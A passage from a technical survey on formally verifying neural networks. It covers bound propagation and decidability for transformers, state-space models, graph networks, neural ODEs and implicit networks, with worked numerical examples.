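Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, adds their outputs to $z_i$ through a skip connection, and applies a small feed-forward network at each position.

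The usual bounds for activation functions do not cover three operations in such a layer: multiplication of uncertain quantities, softmax and layer normalisation. The score multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, and the average multiplies the uncertain weights by the uncertain values. The softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a position's features and divides by their standard deviation, which is also uncertain.

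The division in layer normalisation can make a verifier's bounds loose. Suppose a position has two features, $m+\delta$ and $m-\delta$, with $\delta$ between 1 and 3. Subtracting the mean leaves $\delta$ and $-\delta$, and the standard deviation is $\delta$, so the normalised features are always 1 and −1 (ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero). A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately can only conclude that the first feature lies between 1/3 and 3.

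### One attention score in numbers

Suppose two tokens are single numbers, $x_1$ in $[1,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[0,1]$, and all three matrices equal 1. The attention scores from position 1 are then $s_1=x_1^2$ and $s_2=x_1x_2$.

Unlike the products inside an LSTM cell, a plain product has simple formulas for its best planes. Since $x_1-1$ and $1-x_2$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out gives $x_1x_2\le x_1+x_2-1$. The other three pairs of limits work the same way:

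$$x_1x_2\ge x_2,\qquad x_1x_2\ge x_1+2x_2-2,\qquad x_1x_2\le x_1+x_2-1,\qquad x_1x_2\le 2x_2.$$

For two tokens, the weight on token 1 is $\sigma(s_1-s_2)$, so the difference between the scores is what matters. Intervals put $s_1$ in $[1,4]$ and $s_2$ in $[0,2]$, so the difference is at least −1 and the weight at least 0.27. Linear bounds do better. The same rule gives $x_1^2\ge2x_1-1$, and subtracting the first upper plane for $s_2$ leaves

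$$s_1-s_2\ge(2x_1-1)-(x_1+x_2-1)=x_1-x_2\ge0.$$

This bound is exact, and the weight is at least 0.5. With the other upper plane, $2x_2$, the bound drops back to −1. Both planes have the same average distance from the surface, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, used such planes to build the first verifier for transformers. They always use one fixed pair of planes, which takes constant time per product, whereas POPQORN would run a separate optimisation for each. For the softmax, they bound each exponential by two lines, add these bounds to bound the sum $y$, and treat division by $y$ as multiplication by $1/y$.

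Back-substitution through attention is slow because every position depends on every other, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the input length. Shi and colleagues therefore push bounds forward through the attention layers, as linear functions of only the words that an attacker may change. They use back-substitution for the other layers and stop it at the nearest attention layer. On a small model, this method took 26 seconds and certified a radius of 0.946, while full back-substitution took 140 seconds and certified 0.947. Using only forward bounds took 12 seconds but certified a radius of just 0.599.

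The main experiments used sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, four heads and 256 features per position. The sentences had at most 32 words, and the attacker could move one word's vector by a limited Euclidean distance. The table gives average radii over ten sentences. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the classifier's answer.

| Dataset | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word |
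|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred with every layer. It shrinks much less with linear bounds, but on Yelp it still falls by 85% between one and three layers, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes. Most of that decline is probably because the proofs are loose, although points between the words could also fool the deeper models at smaller distances.

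Shi and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation in these models. This division is the hardest part of the layer to verify, and removing it leaves an affine map. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the proofs do not cover transformers with ordinary layer normalisation.

DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes instead. The noise variables in an ordinary zonotope each range independently over $[-1,1]$, so they represent a limit on Euclidean distance poorly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, credit DeepT with a "multi-norm" zonotope, which can also limit the combined length of a group of noise variables. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) names two further techniques: reducing the number of noise variables and requiring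 the softmax weights to sum to 1.

The two-token example shows why it matters that the weights sum to 1. The score intervals put the weight on token 1 between 0.269 and 0.982, and the weight on token 2 between 0.018 and 0.731. Setting both weights to their upper limits bounds the output $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ by $2\cdot0.982+0.731=2.695$. But the output is a weighted average of numbers that are at most 2, so it cannot exceed 2. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 lowers the bound to 1.982, close to the true maximum of 1.964.

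*Are Transformers More Robust?* computes the exact smallest perturbation that changes the answer, but for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Liu and colleagues note that this approach scales less well.

### Solving the softmax exactly

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the relaxation of the softmax and so verifies significantly more MNIST images. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve one recurring subproblem without any relaxation. They find the smallest possible value of $\sum_jc_ja_j$, given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each token.

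If all scores but one are fixed, this weighted average is monotonic in the remaining score, so its minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. Raising a score lowers the average only if its token's coefficient is below the average, so the tokens with the smallest coefficients get their upper limits and the rest get their lower limits. The algorithm sorts the coefficients and tries every cut-off, checking $K+1$ candidates for $K$ tokens instead of $2^K$.

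In the example, the verifier computes a lower bound on the output by using the tokens' smallest values, 1 and 0, as coefficients. The three candidates for the scores $(s_1,s_2)$ are $(1,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(4,2)$, which give averages of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.881. The lower bound is the smallest of these, 0.269.

No method that uses only the intervals and coefficients can give a better bound, but the output's true minimum is 0.731. The scores $(1,2)$ would require $x_1$ to be both 1 and 2 and $x_2$ to be 1, while the coefficient requires $x_2=0$. In this example, the linear bounds on the scores help more than the exact softmax because they imply that token 1's weight is at least 0.5.

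Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined their solver with CROWN, the bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and tested it on small attention classifiers that read MNIST digits as patches, with each patch as a token. The attacker may change every pixel. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that were proved robust.

| Task | Tokens | Change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax |
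|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large with only two classes. With all ten digits, almost nothing is certified at a radius of 0.03, whereas GPUPoly certified about 90% at a similar radius on a convolutional network. Training differences may explain part of this gap.

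On selected small attention blocks, the method was competitive with α-CROWN and ran 30 to 100 times as fast. In models that follow attention with a skip connection and a feed-forward network, it raised the certified share of Fashion-MNIST images from 5.6% to 14.0% at a perturbation radius of 0.02. For each wrong class in these models, the verifier computes both its own bound and CROWN's and keeps the tighter one. Neither is always tighter, because CROWN preserves more of the dependence between operations.

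### Tuning the planes

Liu and colleagues keep the softmax relaxation of Shi and colleagues and improve the planes for the products. Their tool, BuFFeT, mixes the two upper planes with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and does the same for the lower planes. In the two-token example, the mixture

$$x_1x_2\le(1-\alpha)(x_1+x_2-1)+\alpha\cdot2x_2$$

gives the bound $s_1-s_2\ge-\alpha$. The fixed choice of Shi and colleagues corresponds to $\alpha=0$, which happens to be exact here, but other products and properties need other values.

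The mixture parameter $\alpha$ is the slope of a ReLU's linear lower bound. The smaller of two planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ equals $U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$, and replacing the ReLU with $\alpha(U_1-U_2)$ gives the mixture $(1-\alpha)U_1+\alpha U_2$. BuFFeT can therefore tune $\alpha$ by gradient descent on the final bound, as α,β-CROWN does with its slopes.

A faster version of BuFFeT chooses between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ by checking whether the ReLU's input range $[l,u]$ extends further above or below zero. But with the printed formulas, the range always extends equally far in both directions. For a product $qk$, both distances equal the width of $q$'s range times the width of $k$'s range. In the example, $U_1-U_2=x_1-x_2-1$ ranges over $[-1,1]$. The gains reported for this version must come from something else, perhaps tighter ranges in the code or the way it breaks ties.

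The experiments cover transformers with one to six layers, eight heads and 512 features, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The attacker changes the vector of one word. Tuning made little difference with one layer, but with six layers the certified radii were up to 3.6 times as large as with the fixed planes, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large. On the six-layer SST model, finding the largest radius took an average of 974 seconds with tuning, compared with 11 seconds with the fixed planes.

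The one- to six-layer models again omit the division in layer normalisation. As with the LSTM text classifiers, the balls around word vectors may contain few real words.

### Where the difficulty of attention comes from

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the softmax is not the hardest part of attention, although it looks like it. For a single head with a fixed query, an algorithm can find the exact maximum of a linear function of the head's output in polynomial time when the other tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids.

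To see why, let $c_j$ be the contribution of token $j$'s value. The output can reach a level $\lambda$ if and only if

$$\sum_je^{s_j}(c_j-\lambda)\ge0$$

for some allowed input. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the algorithm can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest possible $\lambda$.

If the query also varies, it appears as a variable in every term, and the products between queries and keys make the problem NP-hard even for two tokens that each range over a box. A fixed query is realistic only in the first layer, because any position that attends to a changed word there has itself changed by the next layer.

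Ataei also gives a relaxation that uses conic programming, an extension of linear programming, to track products between the tokens' features. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. At a tenth of the radius, the output can move about a tenth as far, but the error is about a hundredth as large. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius.

Bounding each operation separately adds up errors that may cancel. For example, suppose one operation contributes $\delta^2$ to the output and the next contributes $-\delta^2$, with $\delta$ in $[-r,r]$. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate upper bounds, $r^2$ and $0$, gives $r^2$. Ataei shows that every relaxation that bounds operations separately, including linear bound propagation with any slopes, has this kind of looseness.

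He tested the relaxation on all the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 768 features per position. It was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The bounds cover only individual heads and perturbations applied after layer normalisation, so they do not certify GPT-2 as a whole.

The complete models in these experiments are therefore small even beside GPT-2, and much smaller than current language models. BuFFeT's largest standard model has six layers and 512 features per position, while GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, 12,288 features per position and a context of 2,048 tokens. The task also differs. A classifier processes a sentence once, but a language model generates an answer token by token and takes its earlier output as input at each step, so a property of the whole answer involves many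 dependent runs of the model.

### What can be decided about transformer encoders

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a word over a finite alphabet and return a number. They ask whether any word makes the output equal 1. This is like a verification query in which 1 is the bad output.

Without a limit on the word's length, the problem is undecidable for encoders with hard attention, in which a head attends only to the positions with the highest score. The proof uses a tiling puzzle for which no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. The puzzle is to fill a triangle of any size with tiles from a given set, following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The triangle has one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and its first and last tiles are prescribed.

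A transformer can check a word that lists the tiles row by row. One attention head attends to the next position to compare neighbours within a row. Another compares each tile with the one below it, which is $i+1$ positions ahead for a tile in row $i$, counting rows from 0. The transformer computes the row numbers from position information that includes the numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. It outputs 1 only if every check succeeds, so it accepts some word exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

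The problem becomes decidable if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits. The transformer then can't distinguish all the positions and scores in a very long word, so if it accepts such a word, it also accepts a shorter one with some parts removed. The problem is still NEXP-hard. If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the word's length, the problem remains undecidable, because that is enough bits to store the positions.

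Sälzer and colleagues left open whether undecidability also holds for softmax attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports a 2026 proof that it does when precision is finite but has no upper limit. The same paper shows that if every attention head instead reads exactly one position, an algorithm can decide whether two transformers accept the same words, whatever their length, though it may need exponential memory.

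Deployed models have a maximum input length and fixed numerical precision, so verification queries about them are decidable in principle. The bounding methods above instead avoid the hardness results because they can return "unknown".

### State-space models

State-space models return to the recurrent design but keep the update of the hidden state linear. In the simplest kind, called time-invariant, a layer computes

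$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad z_t=\varphi(h_t,x_t),$$

with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. The nonlinear function $\varphi$, often a small feed-forward network, produces the layer's output, which becomes the input to the next layer. It does not feed back into $h_t$.

Substituting the update into itself gives the state after $n$ steps:

$$h_n=A^nh_0+\sum_{t=1}^nA^{n-t}Bx_t.$$

Each input appears only once, so if the inputs vary independently in boxes, the absolute values of the coefficients give the exact range of every entry of $h_n$ without relaxation or splitting.

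For example, let $A$ rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 0.9, and let $B$ be the identity. The state starts at 0, and both input coordinates lie in $[-0.1,0.1]$ at every step. If a verifier stores a box after each step, the wrapping effect multiplies the box's width by $0.9\sqrt2\approx1.27$ each time, before the new inputs widen it further. After 20 steps, the box extends from about $-45$ to $45$ in each coordinate. In the closed formula for each coordinate, the absolute values of the coefficients for the input $k$ steps back add up to $0.9^k$ if $k$ is even and $0.9^k\sqrt2$ if $k$ is odd. Their sum over all $k$ is about 11.96, so each coordinate stays within $[-1.2,1.2]$ for sequences of any length.

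The function $\varphi$ still needs a relaxation, whose error widens the bounds on the next layer's inputs. But within a layer, unlike in a vanilla ReLU network, the verifier never has to relax the stored state again at later steps.

Much of this advantage disappears when the update depends on the input, as it does in Mamba, a widely used state-space model. In such a model, a gate $g(x_t)$ decides how much of each entry of the state to keep:

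$$h_t=g(x_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u(x_t).$$

The verifier again has to multiply two uncertain quantities. After many steps, an early contribution to the state has been multiplied by a long series of gates, so $h_n$ is no longer a linear function of the inputs.

The recurrence $h_t=(1-x_t)h_{t-1}+x_t$, with $x_t$ in $[0,1]$ and $h_0=0$, takes a weighted average of the old state and 1, so the state never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so its upper bound rises to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Linear bounds can avoid this. If the old state is at most 1, one plane gives $(1-x_t)h_{t-1}\le1-x_t$, and adding $x_t$ gives an upper bound of exactly 1. The other plane gives $(1-x_t)h_{t-1}\le h_{t-1}$, and adding $x_t$ raises the bound to 2. The choice of plane therefore matters as much here as in attention.

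*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) describes formal verification of state-space models as largely unexplored. Its results concern the complexity of deciding whether a model accepts at least one word, the same problem studied in the work on transformers.

Without limits on length and precision, the problem is undecidable even for time-invariant models. The proof encodes a machine with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. The input word lists the steps of a supposed run. One layer adds up the changes to the counters, using only a linear update. The next layer recovers the previous step from a state of the form $h_t=\tfrac14h_{t-1}+x_t$ and uses $\varphi$ to check whether the current step was legal. A third layer counts the violations. The general problem is undecidable despite the linear state updates because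 the functions between the layers are nonlinear.

The table compares these results with those for transformers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The transformer entries describe the classes that Sälzer and colleagues use in their hardness proofs.

| Restriction | Transformer encoders | Time-invariant state-space models | Input-dependent state-space models |
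|---|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NEXP-complete | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | decidable | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |

With fixed precision, a search for a word that a state-space model accepts can generate the word one letter at a time and store only the model's current state, which takes little memory. A transformer attends to earlier positions, so the same search would have to store the whole word, which may be exponentially long.

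The PSPACE-hardness proof for input-dependent models uses the temporal operator "until". At any step, "$\psi$ until $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ holds now, or if $\psi$ holds now and the whole formula is true at the next step. A model that reads the run backwards can store this truth value and multiply it by 1 or 0, depending on whether $\psi$ holds. This multiplication requires an input-dependent gate. For time-invariant models, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness when the number of bits is part of the problem, so it remains open whether the fixed update makes exact verification easier.

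## Graph networks, neural ODEs and implicit networks

Each node in a graph neural network takes input only from its neighbours, unlike a position in a transformer, which takes input from every other position. The graph is itself part of the input, so a verifier may have to consider changes to the connections as well as to the numerical values. Neural ODEs and implicit networks pose a different problem because they have no fixed sequence of layers through which to pass bounds.

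### Message passing on a fixed graph

Every node $v$ starts with a vector of features $h_v^{(0)}$. In each layer, it collects the vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal N(v)$, combines them into one message, and updates its own vector:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1h_v^{(k-1)}+W_2\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}+b\Big).$$

All nodes use the same weights. Some networks take the maximum or the mean of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum. A node classifier computes its answer from the final vector of one node, and a graph classifier computes it from the sum of the final vectors of all nodes.

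If the graph is fixed, the sum over a node's neighbors is an affine map with a sparse matrix, much like a convolution, and the usual bounds apply. After $K$ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most $K$ edges away, so verifying that node's output requires only that part of the graph.

Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, extend star sets to graph neural networks. They apply the method to power grids, where nodes are buses (connection points for generators and loads) and edges are transmission lines. The lines have uncertain electrical properties, so the method handles features on edges as well as nodes. On two biochemical benchmarks, it proved robustness at perturbations where the tool CORA failed.

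The published construction covers fewer perturbations than it seems to. It uses one coefficient per perturbed feature, shared by all nodes, so a voltage error would have to shift every bus by the same amount. If two nodes can each vary independently by 0.1, the difference between them can vary by 0.2, but with a shared coefficient it does not vary at all. Independent errors in four features on a grid of 118 buses need 472 coefficients instead of 4. The implementation may differ from this description.

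The method also loses some precision because it adds new coefficients for the edge features in each layer, even though the same features enter every layer. This is sound, but it discards the dependence between layers, as intervals do with a skip connection.

### When edges can change

Suppose a graph has three nodes, $t$, $u$ and $w$. The target $t$ has the value 0, $u$ lies in $[2,3]$ and $w$ in $[1,4]$. There is an edge from $u$ to $t$ and none from $w$ to $t$. An attacker may make one change, either deleting the first edge or adding the second. The message that $t$ receives then has these ranges:

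| Graph | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $[2,3]$ | $[2,3]$ | $[2,3]$ |
| Edge from $u$ deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge from $w$ added | $[3,7]$ | $[2,4]$ | $[1.5,3.5]$ |
| Any of these | $[0,7]$ | $[0,4]$ | $[0,3.5]$ |

Listing all cases takes too long if the attacker can choose several changes from many candidates. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, instead sort the candidates by how far they could move the message and pick the most harmful ones. For the mean, they consider each way of dividing the budget between deletions and additions, because both also change the number of neighbours. They prove that their bounds for the maximum and the mean are the best possible. (Their formula for the sum is looser. When it deletes $u$, it subtracts the largest value, 3, from the smallest, 2, and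 so gives a lower bound of −1 in the example instead of 0.)

These bounds lose information from one layer to the next. Let all weights in the first layer be 1, and let the output be $t$'s new value minus the sum of its neighbours' new values. No edges lead into $u$ or $w$, so their values stay the same. The value of $t$ becomes the sum of its neighbours' values, so the output is 0 whatever the attacker does. Interval arithmetic puts both terms in $[0,7]$ and the output in $[-7,7]$, because it allows the attacker to add an edge in one layer and delete a different one in the next.

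An exact encoding avoids this with one switch per changeable edge, used in all layers. Here $\delta_u=1$ means that the attacker deletes the edge from $u$, and $\delta_w=1$ that the attacker adds the edge from $w$. The message is

$$(1-\delta_u)\,u+\delta_w\,w,\qquad \delta_u+\delta_w\le1.$$

The products cause no difficulty for a mixed-integer solver, since each is either 0 or the neighbour's value.

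GNNEV, a tool that Liu and colleagues built on this encoding, works backwards from the last layer. It first encodes only that layer and lets its inputs take any values within their bounds. If the solver finds no counterexample, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool adds the preceding layer and tries again. This often avoids encoding the outer neighbourhood, which can be far larger than the inner one. In the example, the last layer alone is not enough.

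The tests used networks with three layers and a limit of 300 seconds per query. With sum aggregation and up to two deleted edges, GNNEV solved every query on the citation network Cora within 40 seconds and every query on CiteSeer within 120 seconds. SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier, timed out on five of the CiteSeer queries. This comparison only checked that the predicted class scored higher than one other class, chosen by its number, because SCIP-MPNN can't check anything stronger. Queries about whole graphs were harder because every node contributes to the answer.

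With the full property, the tool found many real weaknesses. In a network that detects fraudulent Amazon users from their features and connections, changing the username length to a value between 1 and 10 altered the answer for 29.1% of the tested nodes. This network used the mean, which was generally more vulnerable than the sum or the maximum. On molecules from the MUTAG dataset, changing one edge produced false positives in 12.7% of cases, but many of the altered graphs are not valid molecules.

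Added edges remain hard to handle because a graph with 1,000 nodes has almost a million possible directed edges, and the computation required grows quickly with the number that the attacker may change. Liu and colleagues therefore sample a few missing edges per node, and their proofs cover no other additions. They report that a newer verifier, RobLight, is faster than theirs. RobLight uses branch and bound but handles only changes to edges.

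### Which properties of graph networks are decidable

All these proofs concern a given graph and a limited number of changes to it. The problem is decidable because there are finitely many possible arrangements of edges, and each gives an ordinary feed-forward query. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, studied properties that cover graphs of any size.

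For graph classifiers, the problem is then undecidable. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether some graph makes its output 0, even if the network has only one message-passing layer. The proof again uses Post's correspondence problem, with a graph encoding the solution. One chain of nodes spells the word formed by the first strings, a second chain spells the word formed by the second strings, and edges between the chains mark where each pair of strings begins. Each node compares its own features with the sum of its neighbours' features and outputs a positive number if there is an error, so the sum over all nodes is 0 only if there are no errors.

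Verification is decidable for node classifiers if every node has at most $d$ neighbours and the property restricts features only near the target node. A network with $K$ layers gives the target node the same output in the graph as in the tree made by following edges $K$ steps outwards from that node and copying any node that turns up again. For example, with two layers, unfolding a triangle with nodes $t$, $u$ and $w$ around $t$ gives the chain $w,u,t,w,u$, and the network computes the same output for the middle $t$ as for $t$ in the triangle. It is therefore enough to check trees of limited depth and degree. These trees have finitely many shapes, and for each shape the network becomes a feed-forward network.

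This algorithm isn't practical. With up to ten neighbours per node and three layers, the largest tree has $1+10+90+810=911$ nodes, and the algorithm must also check all the smaller shapes.

The limit on neighbours matters because a single node connected to all others could replace the final sum. Sälzer and Lange point out that verification becomes undecidable for node classifiers too if the property can require such a node. They left open the cases in between. Restricting the network can also help: Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 result that verifying some properties over all graphs is PSPACE-complete, and so decidable, if node features are Boolean and the activation is a ReLU with an upper limit.

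### One step through a neural ODE

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces the list of layers by continuous time. The input is the starting state $x(0)$, a neural network $f$ gives the speed and direction at which the state moves, and the output is the state at time 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x),\qquad \text{output}=x(1).$$

Reachability analysis of a neural ODE divides the time interval into steps and encloses all trajectories over each step. Bounds on $f$ alone are not enough, because the state passes through infinitely many values between the initial and final times.

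To see how one step works, take $f(x)=-0.5x$ and starting states in $[1,2]$. The exact solution multiplies the state by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.607$, so the true outputs fill $[0.607,1.213]$. A verifier that does not know this can proceed as follows, with a step of length 1:

1. Guess a box that no trajectory leaves during the step, say $[0,2]$. Inside this box the speed lies between −1 and 0. A state that starts in $[1,2]$ therefore cannot fall below 0 or rise above 2 within one unit of time, which confirms the guess. If the check fails, the verifier tries a larger box or a shorter step.
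2. Use Taylor's theorem, which says that for some unknown time $t^*$ between 0 and 1,

$$x(1)=x(0)+f(x(0))+\tfrac12f'(x(t^*))\,f(x(t^*)).$$

3. Bound the last term over the whole box, because $t^*$ is unknown. Here it equals $x(t^*)/8$, which lies in $[0,0.25]$.

The first two terms add up to $0.5x(0)$, which lies in $[0.5,1]$, so the output lies in $[0.5,1.25]$. Two steps of half the length give about $[0.586,1.221]$. Shorter steps give tighter bounds but take more computation. In several dimensions, boxes accumulate error through the wrapping effect, so tools such as CORA use zonotopes.

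If $f$ is a ReLU network, its ReLUs divide the space into regions within which $f$ is affine, which makes the differential equation much easier to analyse. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) analyse such systems with SpaceEx, a tool for systems that switch between affine rules. They use the neural ODE as an abstraction of a more complicated system. They train it to imitate that system, prove a bound on the difference, and add the bound to the neural ODE as a disturbance, so that a safety proof for the neural ODE also holds for the original system.

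### Carrying a proof between a residual network and an ODE

The first two terms in the calculation, $x(0)+f(x(0))$, are what a residual block computes. They are also one step of Euler's method, which follows the initial direction for the whole step. The remaining term is therefore the difference between the neural ODE and a residual network with the same $f$.

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, transfer safety proofs between a neural ODE and the corresponding residual network. They compute a set that contains all states of the ODE from time 0 to time 1, then bound $\tfrac12f'(x)f(x)$ over that set to get an error set. Adding the error set to the residual network's outputs encloses the ODE's outputs, and adding the negated error set to the ODE's outputs encloses the residual network's outputs.

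In the example, the trajectories stay in $[0.607,2]$, so the error lies in $[0.076,0.25]$. The residual network's outputs fill $[0.5,1]$, and adding the error shows that the ODE's outputs lie in $[0.576,1.25]$. Subtracting the error from the ODE's outputs shows that the residual network's outputs lie in $[0.357,1.137]$. Both results are sound, but the second is too loose to prove that the residual network's outputs stay below 1.1, although they never exceed 1.

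Like merging neurons, this abstracts a whole model, but it bounds the original from both sides and does not make the model smaller.

The experiment uses a system with five state variables and tanh activations. The error is at most 0.064 in any coordinate. An earlier bound, which multiplies the largest error by a factor that grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant of $f$, gives 0.64. The safe set is only 0.4 wide along one dimension, so the earlier bound was too loose to prove safety. With the new error set, the proof succeeded in both directions.

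(With several state variables, the Taylor formula needs a separate $t^*$ for each coordinate, while the paper assumes a single one. The published bound is still valid, because it encloses the errors in a box, which bounds each coordinate separately.)

Sayed and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid running a verifier on the second model, but it only partly does this. Both directions begin by enclosing all states of the neural ODE up to time 1, and that enclosure already contains the outputs. Verifying the ODE therefore still requires a reachability tool for ODEs, although a coarse enclosure may be enough. The example began with $[0,2]$ and ended with $[0.5,1.25]$. In the other direction, a single residual block is usually easier to verify directly.

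The method also covers only one block. An ordinary residual network has different weights in each block, which corresponds to an $f$ that changes over time. Sayed and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also omit the ReLU for simplicity, though their approach needs only a bounded derivative.

### The exact solution and the computed one

A deployed neural ODE outputs a numerical solver's approximation, which can differ significantly from the exact solution. *ResNet After All* reports that if a network is trained using a solver with steps that are too coarse, its accuracy drops sharply when another solver of equal or better precision replaces the original. Such a network has learned to rely on the original solver's errors, so a proof about the exact solution may not apply to the deployed model.

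One alternative is to verify the solver's computation. Many solvers choose each step's length based on the state, so nearby inputs can lead to different sequences of steps. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* introduces solvers whose step lengths come from a discrete set. The possible computations then form a graph, and the tool GAINS passes bounds along the graph's edges.

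Another approach is to accept a weaker guarantee. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) encloses the reachable states at each time in a ball or ellipsoid and finds its size by global optimisation. The enclosure is correct only with a chosen probability.

Verifying neural ODEs over long time spans is hard in the worst case, even in few dimensions. Bournez and colleagues extend their results on narrow networks to discretised neural ODEs with five state variables. Under each kind of limit on the number of steps, deciding whether a trajectory reaches a given region has the same complexity as it does for narrow networks. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. They suggest that this explains why complete verifiers slow down as the time span grows. It may be part of the reason, but a worst-case result does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify.

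Tools for neural ODEs are still scarce. In the AIhub interview *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), Sayed gives this as the main reason for using a residual network as a stand-in.

### Implicit networks and their fixed points

An implicit network, or deep equilibrium model, defines its hidden vector $z$ by an equation instead of a sequence of layers:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz+Ux+b),\qquad y=Vz+v.$$

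One can think of a recurrent network that receives the same input $x$ at every step and produces its output once its state has settled. A solution of the equation is a fixed point, meaning a state that another step would leave unchanged.

The equation may have no solution or more than one. For a single neuron, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2z+1)$ has no solution, because the right-hand side is larger than $z$ whenever $z\ge0$. The equation $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1)$ has two solutions, 0 and 1. In both cases, a property of "the output" is not well defined.

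If the norm of $W$ is below 1, each step brings any two states closer together, and there is exactly one fixed point. Monotone equilibrium networks (monDEQs) satisfy a weaker condition. Training does not choose $W$ directly but two matrices $P$ and $Q$, from which

$$W=(1-m)I-P^\top P+Q-Q^\top,\qquad m>0.$$

A short argument shows why there cannot be two fixed points. Let $d$ be the difference between them. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so $d_i^2\le d_i(Wd)_i$ in every coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives

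$$\lVert d\rVert^2\le d^\top Wd\le(1-m)\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

because the terms with $Q$ cancel and the term with $P$ is never positive. Since $m>0$, this is possible only if $d=0$.

For one neuron, the condition allows any weight below 1, including large negative ones. Take

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4z),$$

whose solution for positive $x$ is $z=x/5$. Repeating the equation as it stands does not find the solution. With $x=1$ and a start at 0, the values alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A solver can instead move only part of the way at each step. If it moves a tenth of the way, the update becomes $z\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5z+0.1x)$, and the values 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 approach 0.2. For monDEQs, this damped iteration always converges to the fixed point if the fraction is small enough.

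### Bounding fixed points without bounding every iteration

A verifier cannot unroll the solver completely because the number of iterations is not fixed. It can use an inductive invariant instead, but the invariant has to contain every state the solver passes through. In the example, the fixed points fill $[0.2,0.4]$ when $x$ is in $[1,2]$. An invariant must also include the starting state 0, so it cannot prove that $z\ge0.1$, even though every fixed point satisfies this bound.

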